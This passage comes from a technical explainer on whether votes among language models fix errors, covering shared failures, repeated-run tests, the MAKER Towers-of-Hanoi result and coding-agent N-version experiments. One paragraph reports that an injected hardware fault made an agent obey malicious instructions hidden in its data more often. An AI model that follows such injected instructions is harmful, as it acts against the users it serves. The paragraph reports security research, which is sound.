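where ε is the error rate of one reader and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Turkmen and colleagues prove that even the best possible rule for combining the answers can't get below this floor, for true-or-false questions with equally correlated models. They estimated an average latent correlation of 0.55 among twelve models on medical questions. For readers with a 5% error rate, that would give a floor of 1.3%.

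They fitted the correlations to how often each pair of models failed together, then compared the fit's predictions of how many models would fail at once with the actual numbers. The two agreed closely, which is a decent test because the fit had used only pairs. They also let ρ differ from pair to pair, so that models from one company could be more strongly correlated than models from different companies. The single-factor version can't represent such groups, or the negative dependence between the notice reader and the photograph reader.

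The predicted benefit of a vote depends heavily on the choice of failure model. The table compares three models in which one reader fails 5% of the time and two readers both fail 1.69% of the time.

| Model | Setting | Majority of three wrong | Majority of an unlimited number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels of difficulty | 0.01 and 0.41 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Single-factor copula | ρ = 0.64 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
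| Beta factor | β = 0.31 | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The difference comes from how often all three readers fail together. If p₂ is the probability that both readers in a given pair fail and p₃ is the probability that all three fail, the vote fails with probability 3p₂ − 2p₃. In the beta-factor model, most joint failures include all three readers. Two errors are enough to make the vote fail, so a third error on the same notice does no further harm, and the same number of paired failures affects fewer notices.

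How often pairs of models fail together therefore doesn't determine how well a vote will work. Hardware engineers can likewise build different failure models that share a pairwise figure. To test repair policies, Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, constructed 31 failure models with the same pairwise beta factor.

### Networks of agents that check one another

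Models can also be combined in ways other than voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models a task as many linked true-or-false claims, such as the steps of a proof. Some agents each judge one claim, and others check whether a small group of claims is consistent. An agent may abstain, a check may time out, or a message between agents may get lost. The agents try to fill the resulting gaps by passing results back and forth.

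Suppose a check reports whether doors 1, 2 and 3 are all closed. If the answer is "yes", the system knows the state of all three. If the answer is "no" and the system already knows that doors 1 and 2 are closed, door 3 must be open. But if it knows only that door 1 is closed, a "no" leaves the other two unresolved until another check covers one of them.

The mathematics comes from error-correcting codes, which recover lost bits of a message in the same way. A method called density evolution tracks the fraction of unresolved claims from one round to the next. In a classical code, each check reports whether an odd or even number of its bits are 1. If every bit belongs to three checks and every check covers six bits, the fraction x of unresolved messages changes as follows:

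x_next = ε(1 − (1 − x)⁵)²,

where ε is the fraction missing at the start. Below about 43% missing, the gaps shrink towards nothing in a very large network. Above that, many remain however long the exchange goes on. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik extend this kind of calculation to other checks, and find that abstentions, failed checks and lost messages need separate treatment because they don't combine into a single noise level.

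Their theory assumes that any answer an agent gives is correct. It leaves out confident mistakes and correlated failures, so it covers a reader that returns nothing for door 4 but not one that wrongly reports the door as open. To cover the silent errors that spoil the robot's plan, it would need to model how false answers spread, as well as missing ones.

### Three models read chemical hazard pages

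Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied a beta factor to a working language-model pipeline that takes a chemical substance and returns the hazard codes the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. One agent finds the agency's page, another turns it into images, and a third reads the codes. The researchers tested only the third agent, using saved pages so that errors by the earlier agents couldn't affect the result. They point out that in normal use, adding copies of the third agent wouldn't correct an error that every copy receives.

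Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. They were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that a laboratory can run on its own machines. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the listed codes. The system then took a vote on each code separately, much like the vote on each door.

To predict how often the vote fails, the researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on those leading into it. The agents can fail separately or from a shared cause, and the software that counts the votes can fail too. If θ_V is the voter's failure probability and F is the probability that at least two agents fail, then

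θ_system = θ_V + (1 − θ_V)F.

No number of extra agents can bring the system's failure probability below θ_V.

The network uses a range of failure probabilities for each agent. Bayesian estimates depend on a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, and with so little data, the choice of prior has a large effect. The researchers therefore repeated the estimate under 32 priors and kept the lowest and highest results. They ran the network with both, assuming weights of 20% for substances with one hazard code and 80% for those with several. The ranges show the effect of the prior but leave out sampling error.

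The predicted vote in the table assumes that failures have no shared cause and that the voter fails one time in a thousand. The measured vote applies the same estimation method to the actual votes. The last column counts each substance once, as a failure if most of its runs failed.

| System | Failed runs | Failure probability, counting runs | Chance of ten correct answers in a row | Failure probability, counting substances |
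|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% | 0.4–33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% | 11.9–41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% | 0.9–1.6% | 32.7–56.4% |
| Vote, predicted | | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% | 4.8–40.7% |
| Vote, measured | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% | 0.4–32.2% |

Voting was much safer than relying on Qwen or Gemini, but it didn't clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone. In the network, this is because GPT-5-mini is so rarely wrong that the main danger is the other two models outvoting it. An unreliable voter would also remove much of the benefit. If it failed 5% of the time, the system's predicted failure rate would be 8.3% to 10.8%, hardly better than Gemini alone.

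The beta factor had almost no effect on the predictions. With a perfect voter, raising it from 0 to 1 changed the predicted range only from 3.5–6.1% to 3.5–7.1%. This is weaker evidence against shared failures than it seems, because the researchers defined the factor as a share of the strongest model's failures, and that model hardly ever fails. The network omits any cause that makes Gemini and Qwen fail but not GPT-5-mini, although such a cause would be enough to make the vote fail. On substances with several codes, Gemini failed in 10% of runs and Qwen in 43%. Both would fail in about 4% of runs if their failures were independent, but in 10% if Gemini failed only when Qwen did.

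The data can't settle which is closer to the truth. If failures were independent, both models would have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and all thirty of Qwen's came from three others, which it got wrong every time. With one failing substance for Gemini and three for Qwen out of seven, the probability of no overlap by chance is 4/7. Because the failures clustered by substance, there were effectively only seven cases for this question, despite the ten runs per substance.

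Counting by substance also makes the ranges so wide that they no longer separate the vote from the best model. The researchers chose the nine substances ad hoc. The models may also have seen the substances' classifications in training, so some answers may come from memory instead of the page.

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 mistakes that individual models made. The one it missed, for acetone, began with a server error that kept Gemini from answering. The software then required the two remaining models to agree on each code, and Qwen omitted one code. The Bayesian network did not include this rule because it represented all three models as always answering.

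## Do one model's errors behave like random noise?

A vote over several runs of one model corrects mistakes that appear in only a few runs, but not those that recur on almost every run. An overall error rate of 5% is compatible with either pattern, so a developer has to run the model several times on the same inputs to find out which one applies.

### The repeated-run test

Suppose the hospital collects 100 notices about doors whose state the staff have checked, and runs the model ten times on each notice. Of the 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong.

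If a model reads 100 notices ten times each, and every run has an independent 5% chance of error regardless of the notice, each notice has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of having no errors in ten runs. Errors then affect about 40 notices, mostly once or twice each. If the notice alone determines the answer, the same 5% error rate means the model gets five notices wrong in all ten runs and makes no errors on the rest.

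The table gives the rounded expected number of notices for each pattern and the error rate of a majority vote over five runs. The middle row is the earlier mix of notices, with 90% at a difficulty of 0.01 and 10% at 0.41.

| Chance of error | No errors | One or two | Three to nine | All ten | Five-run vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every notice | 60 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Low for most, high for some | 81 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 3.3% |
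| Zero or certain | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5% |

Resampling corrects the errors in the top row, because if the model gets a notice wrong once, it will probably get it right on the next four runs. Resampling doesn't help in the bottom row, because every extra run repeats the first answer.

A single number can summarise the spread. Let θ be a notice's own chance of error, p the average of θ over all notices, and X the number of errors on one notice in n runs. Then

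Var(X) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r], where r = Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)).

The term np(1 − p) is the variance expected from chance alone. The ratio of the observed variance to this term is about 1 in the top row, 3.7 in the middle row and 10 in the bottom row. With 100 notices, this ratio rarely exceeds 1.3 by chance. Qwen's failures on the chemical hazard pages followed the bottom-row pattern.

The test needs known correct answers, and the runs should use the same settings as the deployed system. At temperature 0, for instance, ten runs on the same input give nearly identical outputs, so nearly every error will recur and look tied to that input.

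Recording what the wrong answers were also helps. If the question is whether a door is open or closed, a vote fails once more than half the runs are wrong. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with 40% of the votes if the wrong ones are scattered.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses a stricter version of the test on questions that a model has answered wrongly. The researchers draw 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They call the error self-consistent if all 15 mean the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. The "inconsistent" group can include errors that voting won't fix. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will match it in only 46% of cases, but a vote would almost always be wrong.

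### A million steps without an error

Resampling has worked extremely well on at least one long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, so a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes.

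Their system, MAKER, makes a separate set of calls to GPT-4.1-mini for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current positions of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns the move and the resulting positions, which go into the next prompt.

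MAKER samples answers until one leads every other by k votes. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting positions match exactly.

The formula for this rule has a short proof when a single wrong answer competes with the right one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. This gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes, so if each vote is right with probability p, the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. Therefore

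P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and for a task of s steps with independent errors,

P(no errors in the whole task) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formulas give these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | Practically zero |
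| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Increasing the required lead by one vote divides the risk by about a thousand, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, s. If p and the target success rate stay fixed, the total cost is proportional to s ln s.

Keeping the steps small matters a great deal here. At the same error rate per move, a call that had to produce 1,000 moves would be entirely right only 37% of the time. With 10,000 moves, only about one call in 22,000 would be entirely right, and voting would require several correct calls.

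Meyerson and colleagues set the required lead at three votes and ran the whole puzzle, and every move was right. Most steps needed only three votes, and the number of steps still undecided after that fell exponentially as voting continued, as the theory predicts.

### The step that took 18 votes

A few steps needed many more votes than the rest, and step 10,241 needed 18. The right answer finished only three votes ahead of its nearest rival, so it received at most ten, and at least eight votes were wrong. At the usual error rate of about one in a thousand, getting at least eight wrong votes out of 18 would essentially never happen, even in a million steps.

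The sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this step explain most of it. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In both wrong answers, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. One answer put disk 13 at the start of the new list and the other put it at the end, so MAKER counted them as different answers and the wrong votes were split, even though they had the same cause. If the vote had been on the move alone, the right move would have been at most two votes ahead at that point, and the step would still have been undecided.

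The researchers had checked for repeated errors beforehand by running the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step went wrong both times. But at an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if every error had a one-in-five chance of recurring, the two runs would have no errors in common 11% of the time. The check is good evidence against errors that recur on most runs, but it could easily miss a rare step like number 10,241.

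MAKER also discards suspicious answers and asks again. It rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or in the wrong format. In one rejected answer, the model treated a disk with another on top of it as free to move. It found three legal moves when the procedure should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it hit the length limit.

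Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate because they were so rare, but it had a larger effect on repeated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps in the whole puzzle. They were both wrong far more often than that when the length limit was generous and a program repaired bad formatting, and strict discarding removed some of the excess.

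### Would it work for facts about the world?

The voting rule requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. The puzzle meets this condition unusually well because the prompt contains everything the model needs, including the method, and each step has one right answer that takes a few lines to work out. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated this kind of execution from insight, by which they mean finding the method.

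Some of the hospital's notices are like this. "Door 4 closed until Friday" contains the answer, so a misreading is probably a slip that another run would avoid. But for "Works complete, awaiting inspection", the prompt doesn't specify whether porters may use a door that nobody has inspected. If the model wrongly takes the phrase to mean open on 60% of runs, a vote with a required lead of three returns the wrong answer 77% of the time, and a lead of ten raises that to 98%. More votes identify the model's most common answer more reliably, which is only useful if that answer is right.

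A developer can at least tell from a long vote that an input is difficult, as at step 10,241. But if the model misreads a notice on 95% of runs, the vote will usually end after three answers, just as it would for an easy notice. Discarding long or badly formatted answers wouldn't catch the error either, because "open" is short and correctly formatted.

If the hospital's instructions mention the cooler and the model sometimes forgets it, repeated runs should restore the missing `(cooler-on)` in the carrying rule. If the instructions don't mention it, and the model has no other reason to think that the medicine needs cooling, most runs will leave it out. Errors can also come from the starting state. MAKER could follow its procedure perfectly and still fail if it were given the wrong initial positions of the disks.

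Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between runs, so that an odd reaction to one wording doesn't affect every vote. This could help with the disk lists or a confusing notice, but it can't supply a fact that the prompt leaves out. The researchers have also begun to test tasks in which the model chooses the steps itself. In multiplication of two five-digit numbers, voting on how to split the problem and on each partial result raised the solve rate to 100%, although the two numbers still determine the answer completely.

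Voting on whole plans is much less reliable when the model is usually wrong. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) had DeepSeek V3 write five complete routes for each of 100 problems in a 10-by-10 maze, then chose the most common one for each problem. Only three of the chosen routes reached the goal without crossing a wall. In a simpler two-room grid, 45 did.

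### Half the corrections corrupted

Researchers often test how a system handles mistakes by planting random ones. This measures how often a chosen kind of fault, at a chosen point, leads to a failure, but not how often the model makes that mistake on its own or whether the model makes the same one every time.

For example, the hospital could test its voting by flipping each closed door to open with probability 5%, independently in each of three runs. The vote would look very effective in this test, but it would correct no errors if the real model misread the same notices on every run.

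A smaller experiment by Kumar and Cohen, on the maze alone, at first appears to compare random and real mistakes directly. Their method, L-ICL, improves a model's plans by adding corrections to its prompt. The model plans a route, and a simulator finds the first illegal move. L-ICL then adds a line to the prompt listing the legal moves from that square. After 60 training problems, the prompt stays fixed, and the model gets 100 new problems without further corrections.

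Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the routes in the test of bad corrections. The researchers corrupted each correction with a fixed probability by adding an impossible move, removing a possible one, or replacing one move with another. In a separate condition, the newer and stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the corrections, but the simulator still chose which squares needed them.

| Source of corrections | Legal routes | Legal routes that reached the goal |
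|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 57% | 55% |
| Simulator, 10% corrupted | 51% | 48% |
| Simulator, 20% corrupted | 47% | 46% |
| Simulator, 50% corrupted | 36% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 35% |

The last two rows would show that a model's mistakes do the same damage as random ones only if about half of Sonnet's corrections were wrong, and Kumar and Cohen don't report its error rate. Sonnet's mistakes would be much more harmful than random corruption if 15% of its corrections were wrong, and much less harmful if 80% were.

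Sonnet could plausibly miss the same wall repeatedly, so that several corrections show the same nonexistent gap, whereas random errors would tend to contradict one another. Or it could mostly omit possible moves, which would often do no harm.

The match is also less exact than it looks. The statistical appendix gives Sonnet's success rate as 31%, not 35%, and with 100 problems the 95% confidence interval around 35% runs from 26% to 45%. The researchers chose the positions of the corrupted corrections at random, but the same corrupted corrections stay in the prompt for every test problem, so each one can affect all 100 routes.

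The simulator provides every right answer, so the researchers could easily measure Sonnet's error rate. They could then corrupt the simulator's corrections at the same rate, with the same proportions of added and missing moves, and compare the results. Until somebody does that, the experiment supports only the conclusion that worse corrections lead to worse plans.

### Faults in a robot's pipeline

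Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, injected faults at four points in the pipeline of a simulated robot arm, which had to pick up a red block and put it in a target zone. The first fault gave the planner an out-of-date position for the block. The second could make the gripper lose the block as it lifted. The third shifted the arm's targets out of reach, and the fourth deleted parts of the language model's written plan or broke its syntax.

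Joy ran every episode twice with the same random seed to separate bad planning from bad luck. Llama-3, an open model, planned one run, and a fixed script with access to the block's true position planned the other.

| Condition | Llama-3 | Script |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Out-of-date position | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Slipping grip | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Unreachable target | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
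| Out-of-date position and slipping grip | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Corrupted plan | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Except in the last row, the two planners succeeded and failed in the same episodes. Without the script for comparison, someone might have blamed the language model for dropping the block.

Most conditions were too easy or too hard to reveal much more about the planners. The out-of-date position was never wrong by more than 2.5 centimetres, which the gripper could tolerate, and every planner failed with the unreachable targets. Only the slips produced mixed results, and the shared seed made both arms slip in the same episodes. Llama-3 also ran at temperature 0. With unreachable targets, all five repeats at each setting ended with the block in the same place, so they were effectively one run.

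The last row compares two different pipelines. The script passes its plan on directly and never writes the text that the fault corrupts, so its 15 successes were guaranteed. By Joy's formula, the fault should have struck 46% of Llama-3's runs at the lowest setting and 73% at the middle one, but all ten runs at those settings failed. If each run were an independent draw, that would happen only about 0.4% of the time, so the corruption probably happened more often than intended.

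In every failed run in that row, a format check rejected the broken plan and the arm stayed still. Joy acknowledges that this measures the fragility of the text format rather than the quality of the model's reasoning. A well-formed plan that named the green block would pass the check, but none of the four faults produces such a plan.

### One random fault, many wrong answers

Random faults can also produce that sort of error, but not very often. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) imitated a memory fault by flipping two random bits in one of a model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its output). They ran 218 agent tasks repeatedly with and without such faults, for 6,814 runs in total.

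The damage was often obvious. Some agents repeated a single token until they reached the length limit, and none of those runs recovered. Others made badly formed requests to their tools, and between 3% and 26% of those runs still finished the task correctly, depending on the model. A few faults left the agent's writing fluent and its requests valid, but introduced a wrong number or an unjustified change to a payment.

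Rubey and colleagues then took a fault that had made an agent obey a malicious instruction hidden in its data, and reran the whole set of security tasks with that fault. The share of successful attacks rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The agent did its ordinary work as well as before, completing 58% of tasks instead of 56%. This fault isn't typical, because they picked it for the trouble it caused. Averaged over many random faults, the attack rate hardly changed.

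A fault with a random origin may not cause independent errors. A damaged weight, for example, stays in the model for every later call, so a second opinion from the same copy has the same fault. A hospital could make its tests more realistic by saving the false lines its model produces and replaying them together, including any that recur on every run.

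## Do different language models fail on the same inputs?

Running one model again doesn't help when it misreads a notice on most runs. The hospital could add models from other companies, which might make different mistakes. In experiments with exam questions, mathematics and programs, different models failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Voting among them still removed many errors, but it seldom did better than the best single model.

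### Ways to measure shared failure

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 four-option multiple-choice questions, and each gets 80 right. Both are wrong on 10 questions, and on 6 of those they choose the same wrong option. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 4 questions.

Researchers use several measures for data like these, with quite different results:

| Measure | These two models | Independent models |
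|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Error consistency | 0.38 | 0 |
| Chance-adjusted similarity | 0.31 | 0 |
| Correlation of right-wrong indicators | 0.38 | 0 |
| Latent correlation | 0.61 | 0 |
| All-wrong rate | 10% | 4% |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the first measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure doesn't include how often both models are wrong. It is also useless for the hospital's doors, because a door is either open or closed, so two readers who are both wrong must give the same answer.

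Error consistency compares how often the models are right or wrong together with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be:

k = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

Here both models are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, so the observed share is 0.80. The expected share is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which gives k = 0.38.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues object in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that this method counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their measure counts only identical answers, which the two models give on 76 questions. Independent models would give identical answers on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%, of questions, and the same formula gives 0.31. The full version of their measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options then count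 as partly agreeing, although their first choices differ.

The correlation of right-wrong indicators is the ordinary correlation between the two models' results, with each wrong answer scored as 1 and each right answer as 0. In this example it equals the error consistency because both models have the same accuracy. The latent correlation is the ρ of the single-factor copula, which statisticians call the tetrachoric correlation when they estimate it from right-wrong data. The latent correlation is higher than the indicator correlation, and confusing them can badly distort a prediction.

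The last measure, the all-wrong rate, is the fraction of inputs on which every model in a pool fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the beta factor.

### Three models with the same pairwise figures

Error rates and pairwise correlations determine the all-wrong rate for two models, but not for three or more. Suppose readers A, B and C each misread half of all notices, and any two of them both misread a quarter, as independent readers would. In the first two rows below, there are four equally common kinds of notice.

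| Who misreads each kind of notice | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; A and B; A and C; B and C | 0% | 75% |
| A; B; C; all three | 25% | 25% |
| Every combination equally often (full independence) | 12.5% | 50% |

Chen uses the first two patterns to prove that the all-wrong rate cannot be calculated from pairwise figures. The mathematics is old, as Chen acknowledges, but developers often choose models by their pairwise correlations.

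The pattern with the lowest all-wrong rate has the worst majority vote, so a low rate doesn't mean that voting works. What the rate does give is a ceiling. A vote, or any other method that returns one of the models' answers, must fail when all the answers are wrong. The most that such a method can gain over the best single model is therefore

P(best model wrong) − P(all models wrong).

If the hospital lists a door as open only when every reader says it is open, the share of closed doors wrongly listed as open equals the share that every reader gets wrong.

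### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues analysed models' answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (14,042 questions). They also estimated how agreement on wrong answers varied with each of the models' developer, architecture and accuracy, while holding the other factors fixed.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 349 | 71 |
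| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row adds the separate effects of each model's accuracy and their interaction.

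Choosing models from different companies removes only a small part of the overlap in their errors, and sometimes almost none. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

The comparison with random answers exaggerates how much the models have in common, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of errors, another 20% and the last 10%, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Goel and colleagues' measure has the same weakness, because its chance term assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

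Tempting wrong answers may also explain some of the effect of accuracy. Two accurate models are both wrong only on questions that are hard for both, and those questions may have especially tempting wrong answers. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which tempting wrong answers may also partly explain.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, controlled better for tempting wrong answers. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match. They then tested whether the style of the models' ordinary writing predicted which pairs failed together on ten benchmarks.

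To compare the writing, they collected about 190,000 responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compressed together. A compression program shortens text by reusing repeated patterns, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less space together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))]/max(C(x), C(y)).

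The researchers shuffled the bytes of every response and measured the distances again. They then removed the part of the original distances that they could predict from the shuffled responses, leaving the part that depends on the order of the bytes.

Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer failures. After controlling for the models' capability and for similarity of meaning, the researchers found a rank correlation of −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. Similarity of meaning on its own predicted almost nothing about how many failures a pair shared.

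The effect is modest and depends on the shuffling step, since the unadjusted distance showed a weak trend in the opposite direction. The chance-adjusted rate of shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than the baseline predicts. Hard questions probably explain some of this excess, because the baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for question difficulty, since it uses each model's overall error rate. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether voting works better with models chosen by this method.

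### When all 67 models are wrong

A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, which limits how often every model in a pool is wrong. Chen therefore also tested models on open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions. The largest pool had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the all-wrong rate with its 95% interval, and the rate predicted by a single-factor copula fitted to pairs of models.

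| Test | Models | Every model wrong | All-wrong rate | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 2.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) | 0.5% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 2.5% |
| GPQA science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (up to 3%) | — |
| GPQA science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) | — |

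On MATH-500, giving every pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. A different kind of copula, which allows more joint failures on the hardest inputs, predicted 2.6%. Turkmen and colleagues had found that a copula closely matched the measured failures of twelve models. Pool size may explain part of the difference, because Chen found no more joint failures than predicted for pairs, but an excess that grew as the pool expanded to 67 models.

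The beta-factor model gives the same pattern. If a shared cause makes every model fail on a fraction π of inputs, and each fails independently with probability a on the rest, the all-wrong rate for m models is

π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

This approaches π as the pool grows, whereas the single-factor copula's rate keeps falling towards zero as long as the correlation is below 1.

An earlier version of Chen's analysis mistakenly used the correlation of right-wrong indicators (0.53) in the copula instead of the latent correlation (0.78). It therefore predicted an all-wrong rate of 0.16%, which made the excess look 32-fold instead of about 2.5-fold.

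Even the corrected excess rests on very few problems. The copula predicted that all 67 models would fail on the same seven or so of the 330 MATH-500 problems, and they all failed on 17. Ten wrong entries in the answer key would account for the difference, as would ten correct answers in a form that the grading program didn't recognise. Chen reports no check of the key. There is some reason to suspect the grading, because the best model scored only 83.6% on these problems, although Chen lists MATH-500 among the benchmarks that models have nearly mastered.

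The programming result is safer in this respect because Chen kept only 63 of 140 problems, each with a published solution that the grader accepted, so every problem was solvable under the test conditions. But the excess is only about three problems, and it shrinks to about two when each pair of models has its own correlation.

For the science questions, Chen removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers. Among models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and all 18 models in the free-response pool failed on 10 of 79 questions. In the multiple-choice version, the 52 models never all failed on the same question. That is weak evidence of what the models knew, because 52 models picking one of four options at random would all be wrong only about once in three million questions. A pool of 18 models is also more likely to be all wrong than a pool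 of 52.

The number of questions that every model got wrong also depends on how the answers were graded. Five language models judged the free responses by majority vote. The count would have been 3 if one judge's approval had been enough to mark a response correct, and 19 if all five had needed to approve.

Reading the hospital's door notices is like taking a multiple-choice test with two options per question. In a large pool of readers, at least one will nearly always report the right state, if only by luck, but this doesn't help unless the hospital can tell which reader to believe.

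### A million radar inputs

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities wrote 27 programs without communicating with each other. Each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking a set of radar points against fifteen geometric conditions.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. These 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and a program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 output bits was wrong.

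At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with 115 such inputs expected if the programs failed independently. One very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, raised the expected number. Among the Pascal programs alone, at least two failed on each of 419 inputs, compared with 2.7 expected.

The researchers also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen to about 0.3.

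One shared mistake can account for nearly everything that remained. No group failed more than 419 times. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, then 5,406 of the groups contain at least two of them and fail on those inputs. That gives an average of 130.96 failures per group, almost exactly the measured 130.99. On this reading, the averages split as follows:

| Source of failures | One program | Vote of three |
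|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake on 419 inputs | 157 | 131 |
| All other mistakes | 230 | Less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed only a sixth of the failures caused by the shared mistake, but nearly all the others, most of which came from the one poor program. Voting among more programs would slowly reduce the remaining failures, because the faulty programs were in the minority.

The mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, because the smallest circle that contains the points has the longest side as its diameter. Programs in all three languages made this mistake, and changing the coding system didn't reliably prevent it. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different systems, 87 failed on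 exactly the same inputs.

But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including all 11 written with OpenAI's Codex. Using any one of those would have been better than taking a vote among a randomly chosen group of programs.

### Better than average, but not better than the best

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* reports less encouraging results for voting. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, in five languages and from three styles of prompt. The study discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest through about thirty further tests per problem. A program, or a vote between programs, counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test.

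Average reliability was 88% for one program, 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. The researchers compared each gain with the gain that independent failures would have produced:

effectiveness = measured gain/gain expected under independence.

With programs from different models, effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. With programs from the same model, it fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97% together, slightly below the 98% that GPT-OSS reached alone.

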